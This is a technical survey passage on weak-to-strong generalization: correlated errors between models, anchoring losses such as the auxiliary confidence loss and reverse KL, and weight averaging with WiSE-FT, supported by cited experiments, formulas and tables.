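Combining an anchor with weak labels can correct an error only if one of them is right. Suppose the anchor answers 75% of true-or-false questions correctly and the labels are 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of questions. If their errors tend to fall on the same questions, both could be wrong on 20%, even with the same accuracies.

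| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.5% | 65% |
| Only the anchor right | 22.5% | 10% |
| Only the label right | 17.5% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 7.5% | 20% |
| Anchor and label agree | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy where they agree | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy of a perfect choice between them | 92.5% | 80% |

With shared errors, no rule for choosing between the two sources can score above 80%, however well it uses their confidence. Always following the anchor scores 75%, so the labels can add at most five percentage points, compared with 17.5 if the errors are independent.

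A developer who cannot check the answers would probably find the shared-error case more reassuring, because the anchor agrees with the label on 85% of questions instead of 60%. The simplest form of Bayes' rule, which assumes that the two sources err independently, would give each agreed answer an 87.5% chance of being right, when the true figure is 76.5%. Keeping only the questions on which the two agree would remove the label errors that the anchor could have corrected, but all the errors they share would remain.

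A trained student can exceed the 80% limit if a rule it learns from some questions corrects the shared errors on others. The experiments of Goel and colleagues suggest this is rare. The student was right on only 12% of the questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling model got wrong. Their averages also imply that the two models were both wrong on about 10.8% of test questions, whereas independent errors would give 2.8%. Some of the excess comes from averaging over tasks, since both models do badly on the hard ones.

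### Agreement means more when there are many ways to be wrong

Two models that are both wrong on a true-or-false question must give the same answer, but on a maths problem with a numerical answer they can give different wrong answers. If each problem has ten equally likely wrong answers and the models' errors are otherwise independent, as in the middle column of the table, both models are still wrong on 7.5% of questions but agree on a wrong answer on only 0.75%. When they agree, they are right 98.6% of the time.

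Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no method based on agreement can detect those errors. It depends on the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a model, when wrong, gives the most attractive wrong answer. For two models, Liu's formula reduces to

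floor = s² [(1 − a)² + ρ a(1 − a)].

On a true-or-false question, s is 1. The shared-error case in the table has an average accuracy of 0.725 and an error correlation of 0.63, so the formula gives a floor of 20%.

Liu measured the floor for a panel of four large models from different developers. It was zero on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 0.4% on a broader set of 500 maths problems. It was 3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Models are much more likely to give the same wrong answer when they all choose from the same short list.

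Agreement between models helped a lot where the floor was low. Liu had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. Choosing the most common of the 12 answers gave 36.7% accuracy, while choosing the answer that a panel of models agreed on gave 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. On GPQA, the panel raised the score only from 33.3% to 35.9%, although choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have scored 53%.

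The true-or-false format of most weak-to-strong experiments therefore makes agreement with an anchor less informative than it could be. A developer could probably detect more errors by collecting open-ended answers from the supervisor and comparing them with the student's.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores with one another, which means their mistakes were more alike. The trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and was steeper among instruction-tuned models. Similarity was almost the same on easy and hard questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

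*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for those factors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

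Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models that had learned from entirely separate sources would agree somewhat more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can be close to the right one and that stronger models may prefer such answers.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Suppose 2% of a test's answers are wrong. For models that score 60%, these mistakes account for a small part of the apparent errors, but for models that score 92% they could account for a quarter. Similarity would then rise with accuracy even if the models' real errors were independent.

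*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most recent data, from models judging which of two chatbot replies was better. This task is close to reward modelling, where weak-to-strong training has given some of its worst results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both would be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, more than half of each judge's errors.

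Hossain and colleagues also tested five open models with roughly four to nine billion parameters. These models averaged 66% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. But at that accuracy, two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, over three times as often as two of the frontier judges. The correlation can therefore rise while shared errors become less common, because stronger models make fewer errors in total but a larger part of those errors is common to all of them.

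The most relevant comparison for weak supervision is between a strong model and a small one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open judges. With that correlation and their average accuracies, both would be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 3.7% if their errors were independent. The small judges were therefore right on more than half of the frontier judges' errors. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors were right on only a fifth of the ceiling models' errors. Those supervisors and ceiling models had trained on the same labelled questions, which may have taught them the same shortcuts.

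The low correlation suggests that current experiments, with a small supervisor and a much larger student, involve fewer shared errors than some future arrangements would. If a developer takes labels from a model almost as capable as the student, the labels will be more accurate but the anchor will be less able to correct what is left. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would not help much. Hossain and colleagues express a panel's value as

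n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For their main panel of ten, built from the five open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21 and the panel contained about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth 1.4.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often produced a shared wrong answer.

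*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability would improve with better individual models or access to legal texts, but not with consensus.

### Do models share people's mistakes?

When people supply the labels, it matters whether the anchor gets the same questions wrong as they do. Questions about popular misconceptions show that this can happen, but researchers chose them because people get them wrong, so ordinary exam questions are a fairer sample.

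Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from biology to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. The students were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers then gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. When the models chose a wrong answer, they picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options.

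The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, was wrong on 435 questions. On 59% of those, it chose the wrong answer that human students chose most often. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, was wrong on 1,781 questions and matched the students' most common wrong answer on 52% of them. The largest model made far fewer errors, but they were no less similar to human errors. Its lower error count also meant that it and its supervisor could both be wrong on at most 13.6% of the questions.

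The format mattered too. When Liu and colleagues scored the text of each answer separately instead of showing the models a list of lettered options, the models made more errors and chose the students' favourite wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Some of the resemblance to students may therefore come from comparing the options side by side, as students do, rather than from misconceptions learned in pretraining.

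Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday reasoning. In one question, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both often chose "warmer", although the soup is not on the stove. When a second group of people saw the same question again, they tended to repeat their errors, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

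People were right 71% of the time. The model whose results were most like theirs, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, was right 61% of the time, and its accuracy across question categories had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. But that correlation compares category averages, and a model and a person can find the same category hard while missing different questions within it. Studdiford and Lupyan found only moderate similarity between the model and people on individual questions in the same category. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models and people have similar error profiles, although order effects are weaker and less consistent in models.

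The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were more accurate than people and less like them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. On this kind of question, a more capable anchor would probably correct more of a human supervisor's mistakes, even if capable models increasingly share mistakes with one another. The exam results are less encouraging because the largest models' remaining errors resembled people's at least as much as the smallest models' did.

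None of these studies gives the share of questions that a particular supervisor and anchor both get wrong, which a developer would need to know. With 200 correctly labelled questions, a developer could estimate it to within about six percentage points, enough to distinguish the 7.5% in the independent case from the 20% in the shared one. The developer could also use these questions to see which source is right more often when the two disagree, and so whether to trust the anchor or the labels. But the estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample, and the two sources may share more errors on questions too hard for anyone to check.

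## Does mixing weak labels with the student's own predictions recover the truth?

A developer can mix the weak labels with predictions the student made before fine-tuning or with the ones it makes during training. A fixed anchor uses f_0, the pretrained model's answers to a prompt, computed once before fine-tuning. A moving anchor uses f, the student's prediction at the current training step. Most published experiments use a moving anchor.

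A moving anchor can improve along with the student. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the student's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% during training, so its later predictions would have made better targets than its first ones. But once a student has copied a mistake from its supervisor, its own prediction agrees with the wrong label, and mixing the two doesn't correct it. A fixed anchor would still put some weight on the student's original answer, but it would also keep the student's original mistakes in the targets, however much the student learned.

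### Why a moving anchor needs hardened predictions

Suppose a candidate answer is correct, the weak label gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student starts at 0.9. An even mixture of the two sets a target of 0.6. When the student reaches 0.6, the mixture falls to 0.45, and when the student reaches 0.45, it falls again. The student eventually converges to 0.3, where it would have gone with no anchor.

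Hardening, which rounds the student's prediction to 0 or 1 before mixing, prevents this slide. A prediction of 0.9 rounds to 1, so the student's target is 0.65. A prediction of 0.65 also rounds to 1, so the target stays the same and the student stays there. The table shows what a student would predict after long training on this one question with different targets, using equal weights and a rounding threshold of 0.5.

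| Training target | Student starts at 0.9 | Starts at 0.6 | Starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Label mixed with the starting prediction (fixed anchor) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Label mixed with the current prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Label mixed with the current prediction, hardened | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Rescaled product of label and current prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

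Hardening preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. If the candidate were false, a student that started at 0.6 would still finish at 0.65 and still be wrong. When the hardened prediction has at least half the weight, a question's label alone cannot move the student across the threshold. The labels can then change an answer only through what the student learns from other questions, or early in training, before the anchor reaches its full weight.

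### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues used hardened predictions in their best method for language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − lambda) CE(f_w, f) + lambda CE(f̂, f),

where f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. As with a KL penalty toward a fixed anchor, this amounts to plain cross-entropy against a mixed label, here (1 − lambda) f_w + lambda f̂.

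Lambda rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This warm-up lets the student learn the task from the labels before its own answers reach their full weight. In the example above, the label of 0.3 can overturn the student's answer only while lambda is below 0.29, which is about the first 11% of training when the maximum is 0.5 and the first 8% when it is 0.75.

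The threshold is the median prediction in each batch, so half of the candidates always count as correct. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that initially gave nearly every candidate more than 0.5 would have those predictions hardened to 1, and training on them would teach it to keep classifying nearly every candidate as correct. Burns and colleagues found that the median threshold made little difference for most datasets and model pairs but a significant difference for a few.

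The median rule works only if the developer knows how often candidates are correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so half the candidates were correct on average. Even then, the number of correct candidates in a random batch of 32 differs from 16 by about two on average, so a student that ranked every candidate perfectly would still get about two wrong targets. If only a quarter of the candidates were correct, the rule would set the targets to 1 for at least eight false candidates in a typical batch. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of correct candidates from the weak labels in such cases, and they consider the method practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

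With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student almost matched a copy trained on correct labels. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive fine-tuning, and it also hurt performance on some datasets when the supervisor and student were close in size. This is likely because a small student's own answers are less accurate, so hardening them preserves more mistakes.

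The improvement came mainly from copying fewer errors. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, and most of the drop was on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the supervisor, even though it had trained only on the supervisor's labels. The loss does not stop copying entirely. Goel and colleagues also used it, and their students still repeated many of their supervisors' mistakes.

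Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the GPT-4 result did not come from tuning on GPT-4. However, they checked their methods against correct labels many times, which a developer with only weak labels could not do. The loss generally did better than prompting the student with five weakly labelled examples, so fine-tuning brought out something in the students that a short prompt did not.

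### Products and penalties on uncertainty

Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the weak label and the student's current prediction. In preliminary tests it consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks, but it did poorly compared with the confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not improve the results.

The Bayesian view suggests why the product of the weak label and the student's current prediction is a poor anchor. Multiplying a fixed prior by the label is a single update, but the student's current prediction already reflects the label once training has begun, so the product counts the label again at every step. A student that starts with probability 0.99 on its answer has odds of 99 to 1, and each update with a label that gives that answer 0.3 multiplies the odds by 3/7. After six updates with the same label, the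 odds favour the supervisor's answer.

In a short training run, the product still partly protects confident answers. The first target for a student at 0.99 is 0.98, whereas for a student at 0.6 it is 0.39. The geometric mean avoids the double counting, but a student that follows it for long enough ends up at the weak label. Burns and colleagues note that the product has a practical advantage: it does not depend on the other questions in the batch, so it might extend to writing text.

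EleutherAI tried the confidence loss without hardening, using the student's soft prediction f in place of f̂. This makes the extra term a penalty on the entropy of f, a measure of the student's uncertainty. For a weak label of 0.7 and a lambda of 0.5, the loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.90, wherever the student starts. The penalty therefore exaggerates the weak label and does not preserve the student's own prediction. EleutherAI found the results no more convincing than those of plain cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues had also tried two terms that push predictions away from 0.5, and in fine-tuning these generally performed worse than the confidence loss.

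### Replications on smaller models

In EleutherAI's replication, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B with lambda set to 0.5. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no real difference, it would win at least that often only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that also account for the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p = 0.135 for a t-test and p = 0.079 for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This suggests that the confidence loss hurt performance more on the datasets where it did worse than it typically helped on the others.

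The loss had little effect in EleutherAI's experiment, and when EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall in the results of Burns and colleagues, it found little effect there too. The jump to 80% came from a far larger gap between supervisor and student, so EleutherAI's result is not a failed replication of it.

Lang and colleagues compared several losses with Qwen-14B as the student. The table shows PGRs, and the methods in the reverse KL and selective labels columns are described later.

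| Supervisor | Task | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
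| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Averaged over the six settings, PGR is 0.32 with the confidence loss, 0.33 with the product loss, and 0.26 with naive fine-tuning. The product loss performed poorly in preliminary tests by Burns and colleagues, but it did not here.

The BoolQ results look like a case of entrenchment. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss left the student with 62.2% accuracy, below GPT-2's 64.9%. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled the PGR. The student began both runs with the same pretrained beliefs, so a fixed anchor would have been the same each time. The moving anchor also depended on what the student had learned from the labels by the time lambda reached its full value, and it had probably learned little worth preserving from GPT-2's labels. However, Lang and colleagues report no error bars, and one pair of runs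 cannot establish the cause.

Label quality alone does not predict when the confidence loss will help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the loss on two sets of chatbot replies with six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models. Students trained with plain cross-entropy were only 66% to 68% accurate at picking the more helpful reply, and the confidence loss improved all six pairs, by up to 1.7 percentage points. Accuracies were already above 93% for picking the more harmless reply, and there the confidence loss made five of the six pairs slightly worse. These results would fit a rule that students should rely more on their own predictions when labels are poor, but the confidence loss failed on BoolQ even though the labels were very poor.

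On tasks that test trustworthiness, such as fairness, *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports that students got steadily worse as the maximum lambda, the weight on the student's own predictions, rose from 0 to 1. Those predictions may not have been useful on these tasks. If the labels contain a standard that the student did not learn in pretraining, giving more weight to its predictions weakens the training signal for that standard.

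EleutherAI also tested an anchor that moves in larger steps. It had the trained student relabel its own training questions, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new labels, and repeated the process. A copy that imitated the first student perfectly would match that student's performance, and starting afresh might reduce overfitting. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The new labels contain whatever errors the first student had learned, and only the pretrained model's tendency to learn some rules more easily than others is left to counteract them.

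### Fixed anchors and rewritten labels

Few experiments test a fixed anchor directly, and no published study seems to compare frozen and updated predictions for the same student at the same lambda. The closest evidence from 2026 is a zero-shot method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found, which improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code.

An older experiment comes closer, though it had a different purpose. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025), small models such as Falcon-7B taught GPT-4o-mini to answer questions like a pirate. The small models had the right style but often got the facts wrong. The researchers could not change GPT-4o-mini's training loss, so they trained it on every question twice, once with the weak answer and once with its own answer, as a substitute for the confidence loss. This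 is in effect a fixed anchor with lambda at 0.5.

GPT-4o then graded the answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions from 1 to 10 for content and style. The scores below are averages over four weak supervisors.

| GPT-4o-mini's training answers | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Weak answers passed on through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak answers and its own answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Weak answers rewritten by the strong model | 7.3 | 7.3 |

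Adding the student's own answers to the weak labels preserved its knowledge but lost much of what the labels were supposed to teach. A mixture of complete answers contains some that are accurate and some that are in the right style, but few that are both, so the student trains on few examples of what the developer wants.

In label refinement, the strong model rewrites the weak labels before any fine-tuning, then trains on the rewritten answers. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B replied in pirate speech that it was John Wayne. Somerstep and colleagues put several other weakly labelled answers into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked it the same question. It copied the pirate style of the examples but correctly named Paul Newman.

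Refinement applies the pretrained prior to whole tasks, which Somerstep and colleagues call concepts. If α_k is the prior probability of concept k, the weak examples (x_j, y_j) change it to a probability proportional to

α_k × Π p(y_j | x_j, k).

The strong model answers using the concepts that best fit the examples in its prompt. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the influence of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, even when the examples contain errors. So the strong model uses the labels to identify the task and draws the facts from its pretraining.

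They also prove a limit on simple mixing in the same setting. Suppose training pulls the student toward its pretrained version, which ends up with a share lambda of the result. The student's expected squared error is then at least

(1 − lambda)² e_w² + lambda² e_0²,

where e_w² and e_0² are the squared biases of the supervisor and the pretrained model. If both are 0.5, an even mixture has an error of at least 0.25, and more labels cannot reduce it further.

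Refinement also did better on math word problems. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it substantially worse, whereas fine-tuning on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini made only limited gains even with refinement. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak supervision succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was before training, which PGR does not measure.

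The proof assumes that the correct behaviour is already one of the strong model's concepts and that the weak examples resemble it more than any other concept. If the concept that best fits a person's labels is an author who believes popular myths, refinement will produce more myths. A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), shows that refinement can also leave a permanent error because the strong model has no information about how the weak labels are biased. In the paper's test, refinement kept the answers accurate but only partly transferred the new persona.

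The follow-up found a better method for that simple case. It grouped the strong model's answers into clusters, used the weak labels only to choose a cluster, and trained the model on the answers in it. This transferred the persona fully without reducing accuracy. But the base model had just one desirable and one undesirable persona to separate, and the researchers warn that the idealised procedure behind the test may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

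### Reversing the divergence from the weak label

Another approach changes how the loss penalises disagreement with the weak labels, without adding the student's predictions to the target. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence D_KL(f_w ‖ f) plus a constant, where f_w is the weak label and f is the student's prediction. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* proposes minimising the reverse, D_KL(f ‖ f_w). Both divergences are zero when the student matches the label, so the choice matters only when the student cannot match every label.

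The reverse KL divergence penalizes the student less for contradicting an unsure supervisor. If the weak label is 0.6 and the student predicts 0.01, the forward divergence is 2.09 nats and the reverse is 0.86. If the label is 0.99, making the supervisor as confident as the student, both are 4.50 nats. A student trained with the reverse divergence can therefore follow its prior more freely where the supervisor is unsure, even though the loss contains no explicit anchor.

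Under strong assumptions, the reverse divergence also guarantees an improvement. If F* is the truth, F_w the supervisor and F the trained student, then

KL(F*, F) ≤ KL(F*, F_w) − KL(F, F_w),

where KL averages the divergence over all questions. The student is better than its supervisor by at least the amount by which it disagrees with it. The proof requires that training changes only the last layer, that the possible students form a convex set, and that one of them is exactly right. The third condition places the needed knowledge in the pretrained representation from the start, as the elicitation view does.

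The experiments used preference data on helpful and harmless replies, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples per task. Among GPT-2 models, reverse KL divergence beat forward KL divergence in all 12 settings, and the closely related reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in ten. Reverse cross-entropy also did better on the harmlessness data when the researchers combined each loss with confidence regularisation. They acknowledge that their models were small and that reverse KL divergence might amplify extreme noise in the labels.

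Larger models gave more mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six model pairs on helpfulness but lost for all three Qwen pairs on harmlessness. On a single question, reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is completely certain of whichever answer the supervisor prefers, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same ideal prediction. This makes training robust when the supervisor is right but underconfident, but it is harmful when the supervisor's low confidence is justified.

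Xu and colleagues' own method applies reverse cross-entropy only to the least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. It was the most accurate of five losses for every pair on harmlessness, but its lead over the next best was never more than 0.25 percentage points. Hardened predictions might also help because, in their theory, the bound on the student's error gets tighter as the student's predictions become more certain. But the bound includes another term that the theory does not limit when the loss is cross-entropy, so confidence alone does not guarantee a lower error.

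### Using weak labels only where they are needed

These losses apply the same rule to every question. A developer could instead decide for each question whether to use the weak label, but the supervisor's confidence is a poor guide. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI tried leaving out questions on which the student was already confident, without a convincing gain.

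Lang and colleagues build a classifier on the student to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. They train it on which questions the student gets right in ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer if the classifier gives it at least roughly an 80% chance of answering correctly, and on the weak label otherwise. The method also adjusts each weak label slightly toward the labels of similar questions, giving 90% of the weight to the original.

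The full method, which uses a classifier to choose labels, had the highest PGR in all six settings of the table, with an average of 0.45. Label selection explains only part of this result. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the main task but did not use it to choose labels, PGR with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor still rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on SciQ, compared with 0.71 for the full method. Selection mattered more on CosmosQA, where the same control reached only 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the full method. The correct answers from ARC therefore seem to have helped the student directly, and the other losses in the comparison did not use them.

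The classifier also has to work on questions unlike its training data. Lang and colleagues measured how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one the student could not, where guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, it scored 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ, but only 48% on grade-school mathematics. A student that relied on it for those mathematics questions would choose between its own answers and its supervisor's no better than at random.

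*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) assesses the supervisor instead. A small network reads the supervisor's activations at the end of each answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. The developer trains this network on labelled questions from one dataset, then applies it to others in the same format. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor on multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels the network kept were correct. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

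Filtering made the largest difference when OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B on five multiple-choice datasets. The supervisor's accuracy was 43.1%. The student scored 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% when trained on filtered ones and 81.2% when trained on correct ones. On competition mathematics, random selection already worked well for Qwen3-8B. Filtering raised its score only from 26.0% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when it was trained on correct answers.

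The OLMo2-13B student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, which gives a PGR of 0.81 by the usual formula. Fine-tuning on random weak labels raised the PGR only to 0.83. The student's pretrained answers were far better than the weak labels as a whole, but fine-tuning on the trustworthy labels still raised its score by seven points. An anchor that held the student to its pretrained answers would have prevented that gain.

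## Does averaging the base and fine-tuned weights remove learned errors?

A developer can also let the student learn freely from the weak labels and undo part of the change afterwards with a weight anchor, a method also called weight interpolation. If θ_0 is the base model's list of parameters and θ_1 the fine-tuned model's, the averaged model has the parameters

θ = lambda θ_0 + (1 − lambda) θ_1.

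Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, named this procedure WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. A developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages its weights with those of the base model. Averaging needs no training, so the developer can try many values of lambda on one pair of models, whereas an output penalty needs a separate training run for each strength. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

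### Results with correct labels

Most of the experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with captions from the web. It can classify an image without being trained for the task by finding the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested it on new ImageNet photographs and on five test sets that differ from the training images, including sketches, sculptures and photographs chosen because an older classifier got them wrong. The table gives accuracies for their main CLIP model.

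| lambda | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but lowered it by nearly five on the shifted sets. An equal average of the base and fine-tuned weights beat both models on both measures. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on the shifted sets, no other lambda beat the equal average by more than 0.4 points. On single test sets, the best lambda beat it by as much as 2.4 points.

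The even mix was also 0.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on seven datasets where the training and test images came from the same source. This matters here because weak-to-strong experiments usually draw their training and test questions from the same source.

Wortsman and colleagues also compared WiSE-FT with other anchors. In one test, they trained only CLIP's final layer and mixed the base model's predictions into the labels, which anchored training to fixed targets. In another, they penalised the squared distance from the base weights. WiSE-FT matched or outperformed these methods with less computation. When they trained the whole network, no learning rate, training length or distance penalty they tried gave a better combination of accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted datasets than WiSE-FT.

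It is less clear how good the base model must be for averaging to help. On iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from new locations, the base model scored only 15.5 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model 39.9, yet the even mix scored 46.1. But *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that its own fine-tuned models did better on iWildCam without averaging. The even mix improved every model the paper tested on DomainNet, where CLIP is already strong.

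The best lambda also depended on the amount of data. With one labelled image per category, the base model beat a fine-tuned final layer, and mixes close to the base did best. With more images, the best mixes were closer to the fine-tuned model. Poor labels are weak evidence, much like scarce ones, so the best lambda for a weakly supervised student may well be above 0.5.

### Why averaging two networks can work

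The simplest case is a linear head, a final layer that multiplies frozen features x by weights w. Its output w · x is a logit, which on a true-or-false question is the log-odds of "true". Averaging the weights therefore averages the logits:

(lambda w_0 + (1 − lambda) w_1) · x = lambda (w_0 · x) + (1 − lambda)(w_1 · x).

If the base model gives a candidate answer a probability of 0.9 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.3, their logits are 2.20 and −0.85. Their average is 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66, the same as the geometric mixture of the two predictions.

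In a full network, each layer transforms the output of the one before, so averaging the weights no longer averages the outputs. If two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the base model's weights and typically stays in the same region of low loss. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy along the straight line between the two models never fell below the same weighted average of their accuracies. For some values of lambda, it was higher than either model's.

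With weak labels, low training loss means only that the student's outputs match the supervisor's labels, so the student can stay in a low-loss region and still repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

### Two explanations for the gain

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, explain the gain geometrically. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that the models' weights all lay almost exactly the same distance from their common centre. Models nearer the centre did better. A single model scored 79.7% on ImageNet and 46.4% on the shifted sets, an average of five scored 80.5% and 48.5%, and the average of all 50 scored 80.6% and 48.9%. Even models they made by adding random noise to the centre did better the closer they were to it.

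Seen from the centre, the base model lies at a right angle to every fine-tuned model. The line from the base to a fine-tuned model therefore passes closer to the centre than the fine-tuned model itself, and averaging with the base is a cheap substitute for averaging many runs. With two fine-tuned models, Jang and colleagues give the base a share of

lambda = (1 − cos φ)/(1 + cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two models' changes from the base. If the angle is 60 degrees, the base gets a third. The more the two runs disagree, the larger its share.

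If this were the whole explanation, averaging would do little to remove a supervisor's mistakes. Moving toward the centre cancels differences between runs, but a mistake that every run learns from the labels is part of the centre. Two students trained on the same weak labels could agree closely because they had copied the same errors, and the formula would then give the base model hardly any weight.

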